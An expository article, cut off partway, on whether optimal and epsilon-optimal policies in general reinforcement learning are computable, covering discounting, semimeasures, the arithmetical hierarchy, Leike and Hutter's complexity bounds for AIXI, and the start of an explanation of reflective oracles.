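# Reflective oracles and the computability of optimal policies in general reinforcement learning

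## What is an optimal policy in general reinforcement learning, and what would it mean to compute one?

General reinforcement learning is the mathematical theory of agents that learn by trial and error, with almost no assumptions about their environment. An agent takes actions, receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and it is optimal if no other policy can improve on it. Under mild conditions, every environment has an optimal policy. Whether a computer program can follow that policy is a separate question for computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems programs can solve. Research on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines the two subjects, as does later work on reflective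 oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves query the oracle.

### The interaction loop

At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the record of actions and percepts before step $t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends. Its observations are camera and sensor readings, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

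An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each possible percept, given the history and the current action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action, given the history. A policy is deterministic if it gives probability 1 to a single action after each history, and stochastic otherwise. The agent and the environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and concedes that it suits a program playing chess better than a robot whose own hardware is part of the world it acts on.

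Three assumptions keep the mathematics tractable. The sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount function gives the reward at step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$, where the weights have a finite sum. $\Gamma_t$ denotes the total weight from step $t$ onward. The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ with $0 < \gamma < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards 44 or more steps ahead carry less than one per cent of the remaining weight, so an agent that ignores them loses less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

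Here the weight on a reward depends on the time step at which it arrives and does not change as that step approaches. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows why this matters with an agent that always cares about the next two rewards and nothing later. Suppose the agent can cash in once, for 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step it prefers to wait for the larger reward at the next one, so it waits forever and collects nothing. When each time step has a fixed weight, a plan that is optimal now is still optimal when the time comes to carry it out.

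Most of the reinforcement learning literature assumes more about the environment. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action. The latest observation, which textbooks call the state, is therefore a complete description of the situation. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, a diner prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same dish two evenings running. This is a Markov decision process because tonight's reward depends only on yesterday's dinner and tonight's choice. In a general environment, tonight's reward could depend on every earlier dinner.

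Algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action leads to in each state, typically rely on visiting every state many times. Without the Markov assumption, the complete history takes the place of the state, and a complete history never repeats. Many results also assume ergodicity, which means that an agent eventually reaches every state from every other state whatever it does, so no mistake is permanent. General reinforcement learning allows traps, such as a cliff that Leike's robot can drive off. Leike keeps only one of the usual assumptions, that the environment is computable, and he needs it only for questions about computability.

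### Values and optimal policies

The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from the present history onward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the least upper bound of this quantity over all policies. One can also reach it by working backwards, alternating between two operations. The optimal value of taking action $a$ is an average over the percepts that may follow,

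$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}a) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h_{<t}a)\left(\gamma_t r + \Gamma_{t+1}V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}ae)\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in the percept $e$, and the optimal value of the history is the maximum of these numbers over the available actions. Unrolled, the calculation is a maximum over the first action, an average over the first percept, a maximum over the second action, and so on without end. Stopping it at step $m$ changes the result by at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$, the share of the weight that lies beyond the cut.

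*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines a policy as optimal in an environment if it attains the optimal value at every history, including histories that the policy itself would never bring about. A weaker standard is epsilon-optimality, which requires the policy's value to be within some fixed small $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value at every history.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that some policy attains the least upper bound. They treat deterministic policies as points in a space, where two policies are close if they first disagree at a late step. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are finitely many ways to behave up to any given step, so the space is compact, meaning that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. Value is continuous on this space because two policies that agree until step $m$ differ in value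 by at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, and a policy that attains it is optimal.

Without discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an undiscounted environment in which the agent can claim a single reward, worth $1 - 1/t$ if claimed at step $t$. Claiming it at some point is better than never claiming it, but waiting one more step is always better still, so no policy is optimal. The same can happen with infinitely many actions, in which case one has to settle for epsilon-optimal policies.

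An optimal policy can always be deterministic. The value of a stochastic choice is a weighted average of the values of the individual actions, so it cannot exceed the highest of those values. The agent can therefore achieve the optimal value by always taking one particular action with the highest optimal value at each history. If several actions tie for the highest value, any of them is optimal, and so is any random mixture of them.

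The compactness argument proves that an optimal policy exists but gives no procedure for finding it, and there is no general reason to expect that a program can compute one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that even with two actions and no percepts, a deterministic policy is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. There are uncountably many such sequences but only countably many programs, so almost all policies are uncomputable. The instruction "take a best action" does not by itself give a procedure, because following it requires comparing numbers that are themselves limits of endless calculations.

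### A two-step example that ends in a tie

Suppose an agent has two actions, *left* and *right*, and only the first two rewards count, each with weight 1/2. Going *left* first gives a reward of 0.5, and the second action then gives 0.3 for *left* or 0.1 for *right*. Going *right* first gives no reward but shows the agent a light, which is green or red with equal probability. The second reward then depends on the colour.

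| What happened at step 1 | Reward at step 1 | *Left* at step 2 pays | *Right* at step 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Left* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *Right*, green light | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| *Right*, red light | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

We work backwards from the second action. The best second action yields 0.3 after *left*, 1.0 after *right* and green, and 0.6 after *right* and red. These are the inner maxima. Taking the averages then gives a value of $\tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.3) = 0.40$ for going *left* first and $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12(1.0) + \tfrac12(0.6)\right) = 0.40$ for going *right* first.

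The order of the operations matters here, because an agent that had to fix its second action before seeing the light would get at most 0.30 from going *right*, and *left* would be much better. Because the agent can respond to the colour, the two first moves have the same value. Two deterministic policies are therefore optimal over these two steps, one for each first move. Any policy that randomises between the two first moves, with any probabilities, and then chooses the second action correctly is also optimal.

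A tiny change to the 0.6 also breaks the tie. If it becomes $0.6 + \delta$, going *right* is worth $0.40 + \delta/4$. *Right* is then the only optimal first action if $\delta$ is positive, however small, and *left* is the only one if $\delta$ is slightly negative. The sign of $\delta$ is easy to check when the numbers are written out in a table, but a program that has only better and better approximations to $\delta$ may never determine it. This causes much of the difficulty of computing optimal policies.

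### Programs that toss coins and may never halt

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which follows a finite list of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. It has no limits on time or memory, so a problem can be computable even if solving it is far from practical. For example, looking 44 steps ahead with two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step means examining about $3 \times 10^{26}$ histories, which is computable because the number is finite.

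Environments and policies involve chance, so we represent them with probabilistic Turing machines, which have an extra tape holding the results of endless fair coin tosses. The machine reads a history and prints a symbol. The probability that it prints a particular symbol is the fraction of sequences of coin tosses that lead it to do so.

Some coin sequences may lead to no symbol. For example, a machine that tosses one coin, prints 1 on heads and loops forever on tails gives the symbol 1 probability 1/2 and the symbol 0 probability 0, so the probabilities sum to only 1/2. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows such a shortfall. Formally, it is a function $\nu$ on finite strings with $\nu(x) \geq \sum_a \nu(xa)$, so the one-symbol continuations of a string together have at most the probability of the string itself. If equality always holds and the empty string has probability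 1, $\nu$ is a probability measure.

The meaning of the missing probability is partly a matter of interpretation. It can be read as the chance that the interaction ends, or that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this reading with a "perilous" environment that has a cautious action and a greedy one. With their numbers halved to fit the scale used here, the cautious action gives a reward of 1/2, the greedy one gives a reward of 1 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives, and the weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. Always taking the cautious action is worth 1/2, while always taking the greedy one is worth $\sum_t 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = 1/3$, although it would be worth 1 without the danger. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with real danger, and they find it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about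 what comes next. The missing probability is hard to eliminate under either interpretation, because no algorithm can remove from a list of programs exactly those that fail to give full probabilities.

### Grades of computability

Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four grades between "a program can do it" and "no program can do it". Each grade includes the one before.

- A function is **computable** if a program outputs its exact value and halts.
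- It is **estimable** if a program can output its value to any precision requested in advance. The number $\pi$ is estimable, though no program can finish printing it.
- It is **lower semicomputable** if a program can produce approximations that rise towards the value from below. The approximations never overshoot, but nobody can tell how far they still have to go.
- It is **limit-computable** if a program can produce guesses that converge to the value. The guesses may rise and fall along the way, and there is no known point at which they are accurate.

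Older papers often say "computable" for what is here "estimable". The output probabilities of probabilistic Turing machines belong to the third grade. To approximate the probability that a machine prints 1, we can run it for $k$ steps on every sequence of $k$ coin tosses and record the fraction of runs that print 1. As $k$ grows, this fraction never falls, and it converges to the true probability.

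Wyeth and colleagues prove the converse. Suppose a machine has rising approximations to the probability of each symbol. It reads its coin tosses as the binary digits of a random point between 0 and 1. Each time the approximation for a symbol rises, the machine assigns that symbol an unused piece of the interval whose length equals the increase. Once the digits show that the point lies inside a piece, the machine prints that piece's symbol. If the point lies outside every piece, the machine runs forever, which happens with exactly the missing probability.

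A conditional probability is a ratio, and if its numerator and denominator are both known only through rising approximations, the ratio is limit-computable, and its approximations can rise or fall before they converge. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare limit-computation to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any point and take the current answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but one cannot know whether it has. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable, because an ideal that no ordinary machine can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research.

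The arithmetical hierarchy is a finer scale that ranks yes-or-no questions by the logical form of their definitions. For example, program $p$ halts if there is a number of steps $k$ after which $p$ has stopped, and a program can check this condition for each $k$ separately. Questions with a single "there is" in front of a checkable condition form the level $\Sigma_1$. Those with a single "for all" form $\Pi_1$, which includes the question of whether $p$ runs forever. Each further alternation, such as "there is an $i$ such that for all $j$", raises the level by one. A question belongs to $\Delta_n$ if it has both a $\Sigma_n$ form and a $\Pi_n$ form. The $\Delta_1$ questions are exactly those that a program can decide.

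The higher levels also have a description in terms of oracles. An oracle in the ordinary sense is an imaginary device that a program may query in a single step and that always returns the one correct answer. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which returns "yes" if a given ordinary program halts and "no" if it does not. Post's theorem, a classical result of the field, ties each new level of the hierarchy to an oracle for the level below. Treat a deterministic policy as the question "is $a$ the action to take at history $h$?", and the three levels needed here look like this:

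| Level of the policy | With an ordinary program | With a program that has a halting oracle |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | It outputs the action and halts | It outputs the action and halts |
| $\Delta_2$ | Its guesses settle on the action, at no announced time | It outputs the action and halts |
| $\Delta_3$ | Its guesses may never settle | Its guesses settle on the action, at no announced time |

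Each row describes what is guaranteed for every policy at that level. Real numbers behave similarly. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* builds on Ho's observation that a real number is the limit of a computable sequence of fractions exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any stated precision.

An ordinary halting oracle answers questions only about programs that do not call it. Programs that do call it require a stronger oracle, and programs that call that oracle require a still stronger one. A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy by answering questions about programs that call it, but it has to answer some of those questions at random.

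### AIXI and the question of optimal behaviour

AIXI extends optimal policies to the case where the agent does not know its environment. Its definition starts from the class of all environments $\nu$ whose percept probabilities are lower semicomputable. This class includes semimeasures, because no algorithm can sift them out. Each environment gets a weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$, so simpler environments count for exponentially more. The weighted sum $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$ is the universal mixture, and AIXI is an optimal policy for $\xi$. AIXI learns through the mixture, because an environment that predicts the history badly has less influence on later predictions. The definition does not determine a unique policy, since ties permit several optimal policies and program length depends on the choice of programming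 language. No program computes AIXI, but it is still used as a yardstick: *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper bound of a formal measure of machine intelligence, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, treat it as the foundational model with which to compare their own agent.

That last fact leaves open which agents can act optimally, and with what help. AIXI must be exactly optimal, without an oracle, in the hardest kind of environment, a mixture of all the environments in its class. Each of these demands can be relaxed. The environment might be a single known one whose probabilities can be estimated, the agent might settle for epsilon-optimality or randomise its choices, and the program might consult a halting oracle or a reflective oracle.

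## How hard is optimal behaviour to compute without a reflective oracle?

In the simplest case, the agent knows its environment, the environment never stops producing percepts, and a program can estimate the percepts' probabilities. A program can then estimate the optimal value of every action to any precision. Some of these environments still have no computable optimal policy, because no general method can detect when two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that tolerates a small loss avoids this problem by following an epsilon-optimal policy. In environments that may stop producing percepts, including AIXI's mixture, optimal and epsilon-optimal policies are both harder to compute.

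### Estimating values and detecting ties

A program can estimate an action's optimal value to within 0.001 by working backwards from a step beyond which rewards carry less than 0.0005 of the remaining discount weight. It must use probabilities precise enough to keep the rest of the error below 0.0005. The same procedure works for any other precision, provided that the program can also estimate the discount weights and their sums.

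Comparing two actions is harder. Each estimate gives an interval that contains the true value. If the two values differ, the intervals separate once they are narrow enough, and the program can stop and take the better action. If the values are equal, the intervals overlap at every precision, and a program that waits for them to separate runs forever. An overlap at one precision does not prove a tie, because a more precise estimate might reveal a difference. "One action is better" is therefore a $\Sigma_1$ statement, and "the actions tie" is a $\Pi_1$ statement. Wyeth and colleagues warn that the natural approach of computing the values precisely enough and choosing the best action fails when there are ties.

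In a known environment, ties between actions are the only obstacle to computing an optimal policy. If one action is strictly best at every history, the program that waits for the intervals to separate always halts and computes the optimal policy. In optimisation theory too, an optimal value can be computable when a point that attains it is not. For the problems in *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025), the minimum value is always computable, and so is the point that attains it if there is only one. If there are several, some or all may be uncomputable. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) traces this phenomenon back to Ernst Specker and finds it in the theory of data compression too.

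Finite Markov decision processes do not have this problem. Their probabilities and rewards usually come as a finite table of fractions, so the optimal values are fractions too, and a program can check whether two fractions are equal. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) orders environments by how hard planning is, with Markov decision processes at the easy end and general environments at the hard end. Planning in a Markov decision process is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only an imperfect signal of the state. Over a finite horizon, deciding whether some policy exceeds a given expected value is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Over an infinite horizon, planning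 in a POMDP is undecidable.

### A known environment with no computable optimal policy

The following example shows that ties can make every optimal policy uncomputable. Number all the programs that take no input 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent has two actions, $A$ and $B$, and its only percept is a reward of 0 or 1. At step $n$, the probability of a reward of 1 depends on the action and on what program $n$ does:

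| Program $n$ | Chance of reward after $A$ | Chance of reward after $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Halts after $s$ steps with output 0 | $\tfrac12 + 2^{-s-1}$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| Halts after $s$ steps with output 1 | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12 + 2^{-s-1}$ |
| Does anything else, or runs forever | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |

The action at step $n$ has no effect on later rewards, and every step has a positive discount weight.

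These probabilities are estimable even though no program can decide which row of the table applies. To find a probability to within $2^{-k}$, we run program $n$ for $k$ steps. If it halts in that time, the table gives the exact answer. Otherwise, we answer $\tfrac12$, which may be too low because the program may halt later, but the error is less than $2^{-k}$.

Suppose some program computes a deterministic optimal policy. For each $n$, consider the history in which the agent has always taken $A$ and always received 0, and let $f(n)$ be the policy's action at step $n$ after that history. An optimal policy must be optimal at every history, so $f(n) = A$ if program $n$ outputs 0, and $f(n) = B$ if it outputs 1. Otherwise the actions tie and $f(n)$ can be either. The function $f$ therefore separates the programs that output 0 from those that output 1.

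No program can compute such a function. If one could, then by Kleene's recursion theorem we could write a program $q$ that obtains its own number, computes $f(q)$, and outputs 1 if the answer is $A$ and 0 if the answer is $B$. If $f(q) = A$, then $q$ outputs 1, so $f(q)$ should have been $B$. If $f(q) = B$, then $q$ outputs 0, so $f(q)$ should have been $A$. The two sets of programs are therefore *computably inseparable*, so the environment has no computable deterministic optimal policy.

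An optimal policy can still have to separate the same two sets without the awkward probabilities. We could reserve a later step for each pair $(n, s)$ and give a reward of 1 there if program $n$ halts after exactly $s$ steps and its output matches the agent's choice at step $n$, with $A$ counting as 0 and $B$ as 1. All other rewards are 0. This environment is deterministic, and a program can compute every reward exactly from the history. The advantage of the right action can be tiny because the reward may arrive very late.

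Each choice in this example is computable on its own, because for any given $n$, either the program that always prints $A$ or the program that always prints $B$ is correct. The difficulty is that one program has to make infinitely many such choices. A finite table of actions is enough for a fixed finite lifetime, so Leike and Hutter ask in their 2015 paper for a program that takes the lifetime as input and returns the policy. The logical principle LLPO describes a single choice of this kind: given two searches of which at most one will succeed, name one that will fail. *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability* (2009) shows that solving infinitely many instances of LLPO at once is equivalent to Weak Kőnig's Lemma, the problem of finding an infinite path through an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point.

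### Why coin tosses alone do not help

The agent can take either action in a tie, but it can safely toss a coin only if it knows that there is a tie. When one action is better by any amount, an optimal policy must take it with probability 1.

Suppose a probabilistic program halts with probability 1 at every history and follows an optimal policy. The probabilities of its two actions have rising approximations and sum to 1, so they are estimable. An ordinary program could then estimate the probability of $A$ to within $\tfrac14$ and choose $A$ if the estimate is above $\tfrac12$ and $B$ otherwise. Wherever one action is strictly better, the true probability of $A$ is 0 or 1, so the ordinary program chooses correctly. It would again separate the inseparable sets, so no such probabilistic program exists.

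We could ask only for a program that uses coin tosses to produce a deterministic policy, with a positive probability that the policy is right at every step. *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl, 2013) gives a result, which goes back to Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, that the random sequences from which a program can compute a separating set have total probability 0. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) has a closely related theorem about functions that must differ from the output of every program. *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (2019) calls a collection *negligible* if no probabilistic algorithm can produce a member of it with positive probability.

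If the chance of success were positive, some finite run of initial coin tosses would raise it above $\tfrac34$. An ordinary program could fix those tosses, simulate all possible continuations, and wait until those giving one of the two answers for step $n$ had a total probability above $\tfrac14$. One answer must eventually reach this threshold, and it cannot be wrong, because wrong answers come only from unsuccessful sequences, whose total probability is below $\tfrac14$. The program would therefore compute a separating function without any randomness, which is impossible.

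Randomness helps with some other problems that have infinitely precise inputs. Brattka and colleagues show that no deterministic algorithm can compute Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but a randomised algorithm can. It succeeds with positive probability and otherwise detects its failure after a finite time. For tied actions, Wyeth and colleagues avoid the impossibility by using a reflective oracle, which answers reliably whenever the actions' values differ and can answer at random only when they are equal.

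### Nearly optimal policies

An epsilon-optimal agent does not need to detect ties. If a program estimates each action's value to within $\delta/2$ and takes the action with the highest estimate, that action's value is at most $\delta$ below the best. In the example above, the agent can run program $n$ for a limited time and take $A$ if it has not halted, since any advantage of $B$ is then too small to matter.

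The losses from successive choices add up, however. If the choice at step $k$ costs at most $\delta_k$ and the agent has reached step $t$, its total loss is at most

$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\,\delta_k .$$

With geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.9$, the total loss from a constant tolerance $\delta$ could therefore be as much as $10\,\delta$. Leike and Hutter's proof uses the same tolerance at every step and bounds only the loss from a single choice. The theorem still holds if the tolerance shrinks over time. With $\delta_k = \varepsilon\,2^{-k}$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$ from every history, and the policy is still computable.

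Epsilon-optimal policies are therefore computable in a known environment that never stops, provided that the discount weights and their sums are estimable. Exactly optimal policies are limit-computable. With two actions, a program can guess $A$ first and switch permanently to $B$ if the estimates ever show that $B$ is better. Until it switches, we do not know whether it will. An ordinary halting oracle is enough to compute a deterministic optimal policy in such an environment, because it can determine whether the search for evidence that $B$ is better ever ends.

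### Environments that may stop

AIXI's class also includes environments whose probabilities are only lower semicomputable and may sum to less than 1. Leike and Hutter prove that, for both kinds of environment, if the optimal value function is at level $\Delta_n$ of the arithmetical hierarchy, there is an optimal policy at level $\Delta_{n+1}$ and an epsilon-optimal policy at level $\Delta_n$.

The proof of the first part breaks ties by ranking the actions in advance. The policy takes action $a$ if $a$ is strictly better than every action ranked above it and at least as good as every action ranked below it. "Strictly better" is a $\Sigma_n$ statement and "at least as good" is a $\Pi_n$ statement. Their conjunction is in $\Delta_{n+1}$, so exact optimality requires one extra level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

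For any environment in AIXI's class, the optimal value is limit-computable because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator can both be approximated from below. A program can produce guesses that converge to the optimal value, but the speed of convergence is unknown, so the program can't generally tell how close a guess is. If two actions tie, the guesses for their values may overtake each other infinitely often, and a program that always takes the current leader may never settle on an action.

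A margin solves this for the epsilon-optimal agent. The program keeps its current choice until the guess for another action exceeds the guess for the current one by more than $\delta$. Once all the guesses are close to their limits, each further switch leads to a better action, so only finitely many switches can follow, and the choice settles on an action within $\delta$ of the best. This gives a limit-computable epsilon-optimal version of AIXI. Leike and Hutter also use such policies to build agents with a weaker, long-run guarantee of optimality.

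We can prove lower bounds on a policy's complexity by finding which questions we could answer by looking up its actions. A policy is $\Pi_2$-hard if a program can translate every $\Pi_2$ question into a question about the policy's action at some history, and such a policy is not limit-computable. Looking up the actions of a $\Sigma_1$-hard policy would let us answer every halting question, so the policy is not computable, but it may still be limit-computable.

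| Environment | Optimal policy | Epsilon-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known, never stops | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| Any single environment in AIXI's class | $\Delta_3$; $\Pi_2$-hard in some environments | $\Delta_2$; $\Sigma_1$-hard in some environments |
| AIXI's universal mixture | $\Delta_3$; $\Sigma_1$-hard for some universal machines | $\Delta_2$; $\Sigma_1$-hard for some universal machines |

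The $\Delta$ entries are upper bounds. The universal machine is the programming language that determines each program's length, and hence the weights in AIXI's mixture.

The proof of the $\Pi_2$ bound uses an environment in which two options have equal value exactly when program $n$ halts on every input, which is hard to decide. Halting on every input means that for every input $i$ there is a number of steps $k$ after which the program has stopped. The environment first shows the agent a randomly chosen $n$. It also has a hidden input $i$, which takes each value 0, 1, 2 and so on with probability $2^{-i-1}$. The agent then chooses *Safe* or *Check*. *Safe* gives a reward of 1 forever. *Check* runs program $n$ on input $i$ and gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts. If it never halts, the agent receives no further percepts.

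*Safe* has value 1. The value of *check* is the total probability of the inputs on which program $n$ halts, so the two actions tie exactly when program $n$ halts on every input. If a policy takes *check* when they tie and *safe* otherwise, its action shows whether program $n$ halts on every input.

This proof relies on the tie-breaking rule. The policy that always takes *safe* is also optimal in this environment, and it is trivial to compute. The theorem therefore shows that one particular optimal policy is hard to compute, but leaves open whether every optimal policy is.

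This construction can be combined with the inseparable sets to prove a stronger result, that in some environment no optimal policy is limit-computable, however it breaks ties. For programs with a halting oracle, "program $n$ outputs 0" and "program $n$ outputs 1" both have the form "there is an $i$ such that for all $k$, a computable condition holds". Each statement is false exactly when every $i$ passes a certain test, and an ordinary program can confirm a pass by searching. Let action $B$ give reward only if the hidden $i$ passes the test for output 0, and let action $A$ give reward only if it passes the test for output 1. Then $A$ is strictly better if program $n$ outputs 0, $B$ is strictly better if it outputs 1, and otherwise the actions tie. A limit-computable optimal policy would let a program with a halting oracle separate the first two cases, which the earlier self-reference argument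 rules out.

### The bounds for AIXI

AIXI faces one particular environment, the universal mixture, so the existence of a hard environment in the class does not determine how hard AIXI is to compute. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal machine. Suppose that a program computed its policy. We could then build an environment $\mu$ that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 while the agent's actions match the program's, and gives a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so the mixture includes it with some positive weight $w$. When AIXI acts in $\mu$, it receives only zeros and learns to expect more of them, so the value it expects from its own policy eventually falls below $w$. Deviating would be worth at least $w$, because $\mu$ would then give a reward of 1 forever. AIXI's policy would therefore not be optimal,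 which contradicts its definition.

A second result shows that, for one specially constructed universal machine, any policy whose value is always within $\tfrac19$ of the optimum can be used to solve the halting problem. The machine is built so that whether a program halts makes a large difference to reward, so allowing a small loss does not make the policy computable. For that machine, even an epsilon-optimal AIXI is at best limit-computable.

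These bounds use the value function $V$, which Leike and Hutter call *recursive*. It weights each reward by the probability that the interaction lasts long enough for the reward to arrive:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\sum_{e_t\ldots e_k}\gamma_k r_k\,\nu(e_t\ldots e_k \mid h_{<t},\, a_t\ldots a_k).$$

Here $\pi$ is deterministic and supplies the actions. Hutter's original definition of AIXI used the *iterative* value. It adds up the rewards to a horizon $m$, weights the sum by the probability that the interaction reaches step $m$, and then lets $m$ grow:

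$$W^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t\ldots e_m}\nu(e_t\ldots e_m \mid h_{<t},\, a_t\ldots a_m)\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k.$$

This is a natural extension of game-tree search, and the two definitions agree if the environment never ends. If it can end, the iterative value excludes every reward on a history that eventually ends. Leike and Hutter give the example of a choice between a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. The first option has the higher recursive value but an iterative value of 0, so an agent that maximises iterative value takes the tiny reward. In the earlier perilous environment, always taking the greedy action has a positive recursive value but an iterative value of 0, because the chance of surviving to step $m$ shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025)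 also notes that its two definitions of value differ only for semimeasures.

The iterative value is also harder to compute. With non-negative rewards, approximations to the recursive value can only rise as the horizon is extended. Approximations to the iterative value can rise when new rewards arrive and fall when some histories end, which adds a level of complexity. For a general environment in AIXI's class, Leike and Hutter's upper bounds become $\Delta_4$ for an optimal policy and $\Delta_3$ for an epsilon-optimal one.

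The advantage of the recursive value depends on rewards being non-negative. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in an environment that never stops. In one that can stop, it affects whether stopping is attractive, and if all rewards are negative, stopping early may be best. Wyeth and Hutter show that with non-negative rewards that include 0, the recursive value equals the worst-case expected reward over all ways of assigning the missing probability to histories that continue. They also prove that the optimal value at the start is lower semicomputable under these conditions, but add that this does not directly improve the limit-computability result for epsilon-optimal AIXI.

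The abstracts of the 2015 and 2017 papers both state that AIXI is not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter prove this for the iterative version with discounting and an infinite horizon, and only for a specially constructed universal mixture. In that mixture, one action gives a reward of 1 at each step while a program passes an endless series of tests, and the environment ends if a test fails. The iterative value counts these rewards only if the program passes every test, so the agent's choice reveals whether it does, which is a $\Pi_2$ question. The difference in value is large enough that even an epsilon-optimal policy must choose correctly, so no such policy is limit-computable.

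For the recursive version, both papers give an upper bound of $\Delta_3$ and a lower bound of only $\Sigma_1$-hardness. These bounds leave open whether an exactly optimal recursive AIXI is limit-computable, and the answer may depend on how often AIXI faces a tie. For the iterative version, Leike and Hutter ask whether some universal mixture produces infinitely many ties and whether another produces only finitely many. If a mixture produced only finitely many ties under the recursive value, recursive AIXI would be limit-computable for that mixture, because a program could store an action for each tied history and choose the action with the highest current value estimate on every other history.

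## What is a reflective oracle, and why must it sometimes answer at random?

A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of any program, including programs that query the same oracle. Each query names a program and a probability, and the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with a higher or lower probability than the one named. Some programs query the oracle about themselves and then do the opposite of the answer, so no oracle with fixed answers can be right about every program. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it can answer at random when the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the one in the query.

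### Two agents that simulate each other

A halting oracle is enough to compute an optimal policy in a known environment that never stops, but only if the environment does not also use the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies to show what goes wrong when the environment does use it. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Both players are programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code.

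If two players each try to predict the other by running the other's code before choosing, neither program ever makes a choice, because player 1's code runs player 2's code, which runs player 1's code, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to deduce which cup is poisoned from what his opponent expects him to think.

Better prediction would not help if both players are deterministic. If player 1 plays heads, player 2 predicts this and plays tails, but then player 1 should have predicted that and played tails too. For every pair of choices, one player would do better by switching. A halting oracle does not help either, because the opponent uses it too.

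Classical game theory lets players randomise, but it treats them as special objects, separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory in which the other players are ordinary parts of an agent's environment and the agent can still predict what that environment will do.

### The query and the rule

A query to a reflective oracle $O$ consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$, a fraction between 0 and 1. The program is a probabilistic Turing machine that may itself query $O$. In reinforcement learning, the input is the history, and the program outputs the next action or percept. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains that asking about one symbol at a time is sufficient, because the probability of a longer string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols.

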